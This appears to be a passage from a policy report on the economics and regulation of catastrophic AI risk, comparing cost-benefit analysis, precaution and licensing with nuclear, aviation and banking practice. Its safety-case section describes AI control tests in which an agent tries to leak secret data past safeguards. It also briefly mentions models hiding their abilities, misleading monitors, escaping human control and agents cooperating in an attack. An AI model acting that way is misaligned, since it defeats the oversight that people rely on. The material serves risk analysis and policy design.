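| 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 | 18 | 100 |

The probability of the outcomes falls faster than their severity grows only in the first step. After that, each step adds more to the total than the one before, so the integral is infinite. More data would raise the exponent above 10, which would move the turning point further out but not remove it. The result holds for any positive η.

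Weitzman did not believe that people would pay an infinite amount, so he set a floor below which consumption cannot fall. He derived the floor from a number λ, which resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation as a whole. His formula requires η to be above 1, and if η is 2, the floor is 1 ÷ (1 + λ) of present consumption. If λ is 100, meaning that civilisation is worth 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. If λ is 1,000, it is about 0.1%. In the earlier example, changing λ from 100 to 1,000 is alone enough to raise what society would pay from 9% of its consumption to 50%.

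Weitzman used λ to represent the value of civilization's survival, and thought economists could hope to know it only to within a factor of ten. His *dismal theorem* states that as λ grows without limit, so does the expected marginal utility of future consumption, however many observations the analyst has. He called this a "generalized precautionary principle" for risks with no known upper bound.

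### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's reply

The climate economist William Nordhaus thought the theorem applied much less widely than Weitzman suggested. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected that Weitzman's kind of utility function, with no floor, implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive. The economist Masako Ikefuji traces the problem to the utility function, which may be accurate for ordinary incomes but misleading near zero.

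Nordhaus also showed that a heavy tail alone does not make expected marginal utility infinite. If the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k near zero, expected marginal utility is finite when k + 1 > η. It is finite when k and η are both 2, but infinite when k is 1 and η is 3.5. Weitzman's result is more extreme partly because he assumed a heavy tail for the logarithm of consumption rather than for consumption itself, and people could reasonably disagree about which assumption is right.

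The most important objection for a regulator is that the theorem leaves out the effect of policy. A regulator needs to know how much a rule would change the expected loss, and that change may be modest even if the expected loss is infinite. If nobody can deflect the largest asteroids, they have no bearing on how much to spend on deflecting smaller ones. Similarly, a rule that makes AI models harder to steal might do nothing about a model that escapes human control by itself. If so, a cost-benefit analysis of the rule should leave out the value of preventing extinction by that route, however large that value is.

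Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this criticism, which Nordhaus (2009) made in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that an economist can easily remove the infinity by truncating the distribution or changing the utility function. But this leaves a very large number whose size depends on exactly how the economist removed the infinity. He added that Nordhaus used the same type of utility function in his own climate models.

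Nordhaus had also suggested that governments could watch the climate and change policy if it began to look dangerous. Weitzman doubted they could do so in time, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air remains there after a century. A similar doubt applies to an AI model that people have already downloaded.

Weitzman wanted to keep using cost-benefit analysis. He advised economists to try several utility functions and assumptions about the tail, to trust conclusions that hold under all of them, and to tell politicians plainly when none do. The case for the $5 billion rule holds across very different values of a life if the catastrophe is 100 million deaths at the stated probability, but it fails if those deaths are replaced with a $1 trillion financial loss.

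Nordhaus concluded that there was "no loaded gun" in the data. Past collapses in consumption, such as those in wars and depressions, did not have a tail heavy enough for the theorem to apply. That is reassuring about the kinds of disaster that have happened before, but we can infer little from it about advanced AI.

### How much risk to accept for faster growth

AI could also make people much richer, which the $5 billion rule leaves out. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks what chance of extinction would be worth accepting in return. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. In a later talk, Jones (2025) summarised the largest risk society should take.

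| Assumption | Largest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Mild risk aversion (η is 1, which makes utility logarithmic) | 33% |
| Stronger risk aversion (η is 2 or 3) | 2% or less |
| η is 3, but AI also halves death rates | about 25% |

The first drop occurs because extra consumption soon adds little value. As a rough calculation, $10 million spread over 40 remaining years is $250,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 4.5 times what the average American consumes in a year. If η is 2, even unlimited consumption would raise that multiple only to 5.5. A person should therefore accept at most an 18% risk of death (1 − 4.5 ÷ 5.5) to become infinitely rich tomorrow. In Jones's model, AI makes people richer gradually, so the acceptable risk is much lower.

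Longer lives do not lose their value in the same way. Someone with 40 years left who cared only about living longer would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death for a chance to have 80 years left. Jones's fuller model gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 25%, because it makes no difference to the person whether cancer or AI kills them.

This is an argument for taking some risk, but it depends on AI delivering the cures and assumes that society chooses the risk for itself. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs have low risk aversion. If so, a founder might sincerely regard a 20% chance of extinction as a good bet, while most people exposed to it would reject anything above 2%.

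### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In his 2025 paper, Jones takes AI development as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up almost 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. Jones concedes that the comparison is loose and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

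His model includes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years, almost exactly the ten-year total of the tail company's yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. Half of that risk cannot be removed, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He sets η at 2, values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

Removing the avoidable half of the risk would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP to the people alive today. If the spending is as effective as Jones assumes, the first dollar brings about $3 of expected benefit. Later dollars bring less, and the optimal amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, or about $13,400 for each American. Spending that much would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

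| Change from the main assumptions | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one more present population | 29.5% |
| Risk of extinction is 0.1% | nothing |

Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

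Those zeros show how much optimal spending depends on how far it reduces the risk. At a 0.1% risk, the first dollar brings only about 30 cents of benefit, so spending nothing is best even though everyone might die. The $5 billion rule passes easily because it is assumed to halve the risk for a tiny fraction of GDP, whereas in Jones's model spending a whole year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk. Nobody has good evidence for either assumption. A regulator who finds several cheap and effective safeguards should adopt them even at a 0.1% risk, but a great danger does not justify spending 15.8% of GDP if there are no good ways to reduce it.

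Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. Even with probabilities of catastrophe at the bottom of the range that AI experts give, they calculate that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year. But that figure is for removing the danger entirely, which no available measure would do. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining what reasons it would have to harm or help them.

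### Several catastrophes at once

AI is one of several possible catastrophes, and a government could not afford to spend 15.8% of GDP on precautions against each one. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) showed that, even apart from the budget, precautions should not be judged one at a time when the catastrophes are large enough to change a whole society's income.

Suppose η is 2 and a society faces two independent catastrophes. It would give up 20% of its consumption to avert either one, and averting each costs 18%, so each precaution passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But after paying to avert the first catastrophe, the society would give up only 16.7% of what remains to avert the second, which is less than the 18% cost. It would give up less because it now expects a richer future, in which an extra dollar matters less. It should therefore avert only one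 of the two.

The problem does not arise when precautions are cheap. A $5 billion rule costs about 0.005% of the world's yearly output, so a regulator can judge it without also assessing other catastrophic risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war. Spending on the scale that Jones describes would require assessing these risks together, which no government agency is responsible for doing.

### Rules that give priority to the worst case

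In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Business & Finance attributes their request to the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should slow down and learn more when an activity could do irreparable harm. Philosophers and lawyers have tried to turn this idea into a rule to replace or correct expected value.

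*Maximin* is the strictest such rule. A person who follows it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule needs no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody trusts the available estimates. But the economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that a person who followed it could never take a better job in another city if that meant flying there, because the plane might crash.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls defended it only when the probabilities are unknown, the person choosing cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the other options have outcomes that are hard to accept. The risk of extinction from AI arguably meets the first and third conditions, but a cancer patient who hopes AI will lead to a cure cares a great deal about the gains. Maximin may also give no answer, because a natural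 pandemic could conceivably end humanity even without advanced AI, in which case developing AI and forgoing it have the same worst outcome.

The law professor Cass Sunstein proposed a milder rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). Under it, regulators should count unlikely catastrophes at their full expected cost, including the panic and disruption that follow, and be willing to pay something extra to prevent them, much as a household pays more for fire insurance than it expects to claim. They should also look for the cheapest effective precaution and check that it does not create a catastrophic risk of its own.

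This avoids the absurdities of maximin, but Sunstein's rule does not set the size of the extra payment. One way to estimate it is from the utility function. A $1 trillion loss is roughly 1% of the world's yearly output, and if everyone shared it equally, an η of 2 would justify paying only about 1% more than the expected loss. The benefit of the $5 billion rule would have to be ten times as large to justify its cost. A country that bore the whole loss should pay a larger premium, and so should a society that faced collapse. But precaution does not justify a rule that fails on expected value when the disaster is financial and the whole world could absorb it.

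### The value of waiting

Cost-benefit analysis often compares acting now with never acting, but a regulator may also be able to wait and learn. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible, using the example of building on wild land.

Suppose a new AI system would bring the public $1 trillion in benefits but has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would cost $10 trillion. Nobody could withdraw the system after its release. Waiting a year for tests would reduce the benefits by $100 billion. Releasing the system now is worth $500 billion on average ($1 trillion − 5% × $10 trillion), so it is better than a ban. Whether it is better than waiting depends on what the tests would reveal.

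| | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests would find any flaw | $500 billion | $855 billion |
| Tests would find half of all flaws | $500 billion | $628 billion |
| Tests would find nothing | $500 billion | $400 billion |
| Tests would find any flaw, but the developer could also withdraw a flawed system after $100 billion of damage | $945 billion | $855 billion |

Delaying a release is worthwhile if the harm is irreversible and the delay produces information. If faults appear only when people use the system, waiting a year without using it would reveal none of them, and a limited release that the developer could reverse would be better.

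Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a technology that spreads through many sectors while society learns about its dangers. The best adoption path starts slowly and usually speeds up later. Gans (2024) describes this result as a precautionary motive for delay. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

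Companies adopt AI at the wrong pace when they do not bear all the damage it causes. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* concludes that a uniform rule for every sector would help but usually not be enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best combination might be a tax on machine learning together with restrictions on particular uses. A government could then permit AI in bookkeeping long before permitting it to run a power grid. These measures would do less about a dangerous model that its developer had not yet released to anyone.

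The strongest objection to delay is that people would die in the meantime whom AI could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in six million more deaths. To offset them, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. If the danger were instead a catastrophe that killed 100 million people, the delay would have to lower its probability by six percentage points. If AI would also have raised world output by 1%, the year's delay would also cost about $1 trillion.

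These figures favour delay for someone who thinks a year of safety work would noticeably reduce a real risk of extinction. They favour speed if the danger seems smaller or the year seems likely to be wasted. Delay can also prolong other dangers. Jones mentions work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth might shorten the period when humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for safety.

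Jones's comparison in *The AI Dilemma* leaves out the option of a pause. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended his model to include one. In August 2025 its author found an error in the code. In the corrected results, some pause was best in certain cases where it had not been in the original results.

### Resilience instead of precaution

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not base policy on any of these calculations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than on keeping dangerous capabilities out of people's hands.

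Part of their case is practical. A request for a persuasive email does not show the model whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put more of the defence in email filters and other systems closer to the harm. They also think that restrictions on who may build or share advanced models would be hard to enforce and would leave the world dependent on a few companies, so that a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone at once. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

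Spending on resilience can have measurable benefits even if no AI catastrophe occurs. Suppose a government spends $5 billion a year on detecting new diseases, and this prevents 1,000 deaths a year from ordinary outbreaks. At $10 million a life, the benefit is $10 billion a year, twice the cost, even if no one ever uses AI to make a pathogen. People who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe can therefore agree to fund the programme.

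Resilience works well against blackouts but not against extinction. It can also be slow in the cases where AI might speed up an attack. An electricity company can install backup controls in advance, but scientists need time to develop a vaccine for a pathogen they have never seen, and factories need more time to make it.

If hospitals and power companies have to pay for their own protection against AI, resilience also shifts some of the cost of the danger away from the developers who create it. A tax on developers could pay for the defences, but it would require the kind of regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor view with suspicion.

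The later attack on Hugging Face partly supports each side. OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible, so the slow spread of AI through the economy did not protect against the attack, though better network security would have.

A regulator can use both approaches. In the earlier event tree for an attack on a power grid, halving the failure rates of both the model's safeguards and the grid's operators would cut the risk to a quarter. A temporary limit on a dangerous capability could also allow time to strengthen hospitals and power companies against it, though somebody would have to do that work.

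## Safety limits and licensing for other hazards

Regulators of nuclear plants, airliners, chemical works and banks set a limit on risk, require each company to show that it is within the limit, and can stop it operating if it is not. They rarely charge companies for the risks they create, partly because nobody can collect full damages after a catastrophe. Another argument for limits would hold even if every company could pay those damages.

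### When a limit works better than a charge

A government can get companies to take more care by charging them for risk, as Trout's proposed fee on training runs would, or by requiring a minimum level of safety. If it knew exactly what safety cost, it could get the same result either way. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which works better when the government does not know the cost.

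A company that faces a charge adds safeguards until the next one would cost more than the charge it avoids. The level of safety is therefore uncertain, because the company installs fewer safeguards if they turn out to be expensive. Under a limit, the company installs the required number whatever they cost, so the cost is uncertain instead.

Suppose a regulator wants a developer to install ten units of safeguards. At that level, the regulator expects one more unit to cost $10 million and prevent $10 million of harm. The true cost is equally likely to be $4 million higher or $4 million lower, and each extra unit costs $1 million more than the one before. If the regulator charges $10 million for each missing unit, the developer will install six units when costs are high and fourteen when they are low. How much this variation matters depends on how quickly harm grows as the number of missing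 units rises.

| | Harm grows slowly (each missing unit does $0.25 million more harm than the last) | Harm grows quickly ($4 million more) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss under a charge, compared with a perfect decision | $0.4 million | $25.6 million |
| Average loss under a limit | $6.4 million | $1.6 million |

When harm grows slowly, the developer is right to do less if safety is expensive, and the charge lets it. When harm grows quickly, cutting ten units to six is a costly mistake. Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a charge over a limit is

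σ² × (c − d) ÷ (2c²)

where σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, c is how steeply the marginal cost rises, and d is how steeply the marginal damage rises. The limit is better whenever d is larger than c. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. A government that only named a price per flight might get too few, which would be a disaster.

Charges work best when many companies have unrelated costs, because those that can reduce harm cheaply will make most of the reductions. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and they use similar methods. Weitzman also found that limits do better when costs and harm rise together. A more capable model may be both harder to safeguard and more dangerous if its safeguards fail. In the example, if the harm from a missing unit also rose or fell by $4 million with the cost, the limit would be better by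 $10 million even where harm grows slowly.

The argument favours limits only for some hazards. Each of the routine company's mistakes does about as much harm as the last, so a charge per mistake suits it well. A charge would suit the tail company too, if anyone could measure its risk. Each increase of 1 in 1,000 in the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe adds $1 billion of expected loss. Marginal damage is therefore constant, and Weitzman's formula favours a charge in that case.

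The case for limiting AI risk therefore depends on what a regulator can observe. It cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe, but it can check whether a test environment is sealed or whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Harm may rise very steeply if the environment is no longer sealed or the model gains that ability. Weitzman makes a similar point about open-pit mines, where officials would struggle to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but can easily check what equipment the mine uses.

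### Nuclear power: core damage once in 10,000 years

The NRC adopted safety goals for nuclear plants in 1986, following recommendations from the commission that investigated Three Mile Island. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so a plant could add about 5 in 10 million.

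Health effects are hard to calculate, so the NRC also uses a benchmark for core damage, an earlier step in an accident. A reactor should suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, called this a subsidiary objective and discussed whether to make it a fundamental goal. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, noted that the safety goals were not a regulation, although they influenced how the NRC analysed new requirements.

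To get a licence, a company has to show that its nuclear plant would survive a set list of accidents even if a safety component failed at the same time. It then uses event trees to calculate how often core damage would be expected. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors work at every plant, and the agency can shut a plant down, as it did with Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

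The benchmark applies to each reactor separately, so if each of America's roughly 95 reactors only just met it, the country would have a core-damage accident about once a century. The worldwide record of two or three accidents per 10,000 reactor-years is worse than the benchmark.

The health goals also leave out much of the harm. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima, but the accident forced whole towns to evacuate and cost more than $100 billion. Japan's regulator has since set an interim limit on releases of radioactive caesium, which can make land uninhabitable for years. An AI limit that counted only deaths would likewise leave out a cyberattack that destroyed a country's bank records.

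### Aviation: one catastrophe in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits for failures with worse effects. The figures below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on meeting the agency's rules.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
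| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance of one in ten million equally among them, which gave one in a billion per flight hour for each. They chose 100 to avoid analysing every hazard together.

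No manufacturer could confirm this figure by flying, because it would take three billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Manufacturers instead calculate it from the failure rates of components, but the FAA also requires, with rare exceptions, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. If one sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

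The FAA accepts that engineers cannot test every state of a complex system, so it lets manufacturers rely partly on a disciplined design process. That process must be stricter where a fault would do more harm. The FAA also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to pilots' mistakes.

The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification with a dangerous design. Its new automatic system, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. A faulty sensor reading could make MCAS do this repeatedly while the pilots fought to pull the nose up. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The MAX had two catastrophic failures in less than five months, although by the FAA's definition such a failure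 should not happen even once in the working lives of all aircraft of a type.

In its later review, the FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue. The ban on single failures did not prevent this because it applies only to catastrophic ones. Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. After the crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots had not responded as the safety assessment assumed. Boeing's wrong assumption about pilots had put the fault in the wrong severity category, which had a much weaker limit.

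The FAA also had poor information. MCAS began as a fairly mild system for high-speed turns, and Boeing later made it much more aggressive so it would work at low speeds. Boeing's documents on MCAS were fragmented and incomplete, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, examined how the FAA had approved the aircraft. The FAA had approved the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to reassess only the parts that had changed and those the changes affected. The panel found that this approach worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their combined effect. It added that a complex aircraft could comply with every rule and still be unsafe. A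 developer that updates an approved AI model every few weeks could run into the same problem.

The FAA had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX but did not use it in time to prevent a second crash. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying.

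The whole system has still worked remarkably well. The panel put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. It blamed the way Boeing and the FAA had applied the standards to the MAX, and wanted the standards modernised rather than abandoned.

### Britain's limit for accidents that kill 50 people

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three groups in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001): unacceptable whatever the benefits, tolerable if the operator keeps reducing the risk, and so low that the risk is broadly acceptable. For a member of the public, the tolerable range runs from a 1 in a million to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year.

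In the middle group, an operator must make the risk *as low as reasonably practicable*. It has to adopt established good practice and then any further precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, a safeguard that halves a 1 in 5,000 yearly risk of an accident killing 50 people saves an average of 0.005 lives a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, valued a life at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned ten as a possible upper limit on the ratio of cost to benefit. The safeguard's benefit is then £8,250 a year, and the operator might have to buy it even if it cost £82,500 a year.

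The $5 billion AI rule from the previous section failed an ordinary cost-benefit test for a $1 trillion financial loss because it cost ten times as much as it saved. Under HSE's approach, the same ratio would put the rule on the borderline.

HSE also regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at one industrial site as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This limit came from a political judgement. In the debate over a cluster of fuel and chemical plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, ministers decided that the risk there was just tolerable after improvements.

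The guidance for major hazard sites, which HSE has since withdrawn, extended the limit to other accidents by assuming that the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. The highest tolerable frequency per year is then 0.01 divided by the number of deaths.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | once in 5,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100,000 years |
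| 100,000 or more | once in 10 million years |
| 50 million or more | once in 5 billion years |

If a life is valued at $10 million, the tail company's $1 trillion loss is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. The company's risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would be 10,000 times too high.

HSE never meant the limit to apply to accidents this large, and warned that the figure might not be suitable even for dam bursts. A company whose risk was exactly on this line for every size of accident from one death to 50 million would kill an average of only 0.18 people a year, while road accidents kill about 1,600 a year in Britain. Someone who cared only about average deaths would think the line far too strict for a technology with large benefits.

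Nobody could demonstrate that a capable AI system had a yearly risk as low as 1 in 5 billion. By the 3/n rule, that would take 15 billion years without an accident, longer than the universe has existed. A developer could try to calculate the risk instead. If attackers made ten attempts a year against four independent barriers that each failed once in 500 attempts, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 6 billion, just inside the limit. But if one attack in a million could defeat all four barriers together, the risk would be 1 in 100,000, or 50,000 times the limit.

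The argument could also be wrong. If a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 5 million to keep the risk under 1 in 5 billion, and no engineer's work is that reliable. A developer might reasonably convince a regulator that a small bookkeeping model has no way to kill 50 million people. The FAA accepts some arguments of this kind, when physics makes a failure so implausible that nobody expects it ever to happen. In accepting one, a regulator judges that there is no known route to disaster, and expressing that judgement as 1 in 5 billion adds no information.

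### Bank capital and stress tests

A bank's *capital* is the shareholders' part of its funding, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1988 the Basel Accord, an agreement between the main financial regulators, set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted for risk so that a mortgage counted half as much as a business loan of the same size.

A second accord in 2004 let large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. Its formula was meant to require enough capital to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand, which is also how often the tail company causes a catastrophe. In the summer of 2007, the British bank Northern Rock received permission to use its models and announced a higher dividend. That September, its depositors queued to withdraw their money. Lehman Brothers reported a main capital ratio of about 11%, well above the minimum,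 shortly before it collapsed in 2008.

The models relied on data from good years and underestimated how many loans would fail together. The capital rules also did little to ensure that a bank could find cash if its lenders withdrew their funding. Banks that used their own models had a reason to prefer low risk estimates, which let them lend more with the same capital.

Regulators responded by adding limits that did not depend on the models. The third accord, from 2010, raised the minimum for the most reliable kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of weighted assets, plus a 2.5% buffer. It also required capital of at least 3% of total assets and other commitments, with no risk weighting. The 3% rule is crude because it treats a government bond like a risky loan, but a bank cannot evade it by adjusting a model.

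Regulators also used *stress tests* more, which check whether a bank would survive a specified disaster. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banks against a deeper recession, published the results, and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total.

A stress test can miss risks that its assumptions leave out. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac regularly passed their regulator's test before the crisis, but the regulator had not updated its model as mortgages became riskier, and the government had to take the companies over in 2008. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 largely because rates had risen, though it had not yet had to take the test. Tests of an AI model have the same weakness because they measure only the dangers that the testers thought of.

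### How the common design would transfer to AI

These regulators require evidence of safety before operation, several independent layers of protection, and inspections, and they can stop a company from operating. Most of these measures could apply to frontier AI with some changes.

If a licence for frontier AI required evidence of safety before operation, developers would have to provide that evidence before much of the training and testing, as well as before sale. A licence required only at release would not have covered the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

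Layers of protection help only if they do not fail together. The FAA asks manufacturers to look for three causes of joint failure: equipment installed so close together that one fault damages both, outside events such as fire or a bird strike, and errors in a shared design. An AI developer could similarly check whether many supposedly separate tests rely on the same service, and whether the model's own mistaken reasoning can mislead a monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic found these two weaknesses in their own systems.

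Aviation also has rules about hidden faults, which AI developers could adopt cheaply. If a catastrophe needs only two failures and one of them could go unnoticed, the FAA's guidance limits the chance of the hidden one to 1 in 1,000. That chance is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks. If a monitor breaks once in 10,000 hours on average and staff check it monthly, it has about a 7% chance of being broken by the next check. Daily checks reduce this to 0.24%, and hourly checks to 0.01%. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests was a hidden fault of this kind.

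The evaluators that Amodei wants inside every developer would resemble the NRC's inspectors if the developer did not choose or pay them. The NRC's power to halt operations is harder to apply to AI, because a regulator cannot stop people from running models they have already downloaded. For those models, regulators have to rely almost entirely on evidence gathered before release.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

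A *risk tolerance threshold* is a stated limit on how probable a harm of a given size may be. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) considers how to use one and compares it with a *capability threshold*, which specifies an ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, that a model must not have without stronger safeguards.

Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself, but they are much harder to check. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk the public should bear.

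Suppose a regulator adopts the British line for attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, which allows one such attack every 100,000 years. Suppose also that attackers make ten attempts a year to get a model's help, and that one in 100 of those who succeed carries out such an attack. To meet the limit, the safeguards could fail in at most 1 in 10,000 attempts. Testers could support that figure with 30,000 realistic attempts that all failed, which is a lot of work but possible with automation. For attacks that kill 50 million people, they would need 1.5 billion failed attempts.

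The calculation for 1,000 deaths still rests on guesses that there will be ten attempts a year and that automated tests resemble real attacks. If there were 100 attempts a year, the safeguards would have to be ten times as reliable. A clever person may also eventually find an attack unlike those in the tests. But these assumptions are at least explicit, and the regulator can revise them when it learns how often people try.

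### Safety cases

The company could present such a calculation in a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, following a 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. A safety case suits new technology because the regulator does not have to write detailed rules in advance. The company explains how its system could fail and why it probably will not, and the regulator looks for gaps in the argument.

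In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues work through the example of a developer that uses an AI agent internally and worries that it might leak secret data. Testers tell the model to try its hardest to leak the data while the company's safeguards are running. The argument for safety holds only if the tests drew out the model's full ability, the safeguards work as well in real use as in the tests, and the developer left a cautious margin when using the test results to predict what would happen in real use.

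The July attack shows how the middle assumption could fail. Testing one agent at a time would have revealed little about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate. A regulator reading the safety case could have asked what would happen if agents cooperated, but it might not have thought of the question either.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to human attackers. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get past an AI model's safeguards, and the developer uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how many would give up. The developer updates this estimate after release so that it can respond when someone publishes a new way around the safeguards. This makes the safety case a continuing duty, which suits AI better than a certificate that lasts for decades.

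The most serious objection is that engineers have no accepted account of how AI systems fail. A reactor's designers know what happens when a pump stops, but AI developers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did, as Anthropic found with its own incidents. Without that understanding, a safety case can become a well-organised list of reasons for confidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

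This objection is weakest for arguments about what a model cannot do, because testers can check those fairly directly, although a model might hide its abilities. Until researchers can support arguments that a very capable model would choose not to cause harm, where the objection is strongest, a regulator could accept only safety cases that would still hold if the model tried to misbehave, but some capable systems might then get no licence.

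### What licensing costs

Licensing can be slow and expensive. The American company NuScale said it spent more than $500 million preparing to have its small nuclear reactor certified. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's technical review lasted from 2017 to 2020, and the certification became final in 2023. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a review of that length would amount to a ban.

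A regulator could license the developer and its safety procedures, then require a shorter assessment of each model. Small updates might need only a few tests, but the regulator would also have to assess their combined effect periodically.

A large fixed cost also favours companies that are already rich. A $500 million licence would cost about 0.2% of what Anthropic could pay, but ten times the total assets of a start-up with $50 million. The regulator can exempt models that are far from any dangerous capability. HSE notes that Britain normally reserves formal licensing for activities that could put large numbers of people at high risk if poorly managed, such as making explosives or running a reactor. On that basis, few start-ups would need a licence. Those that did would be the strongest challengers to the existing developers, so a government that cared about competition might pay for their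 assessments.

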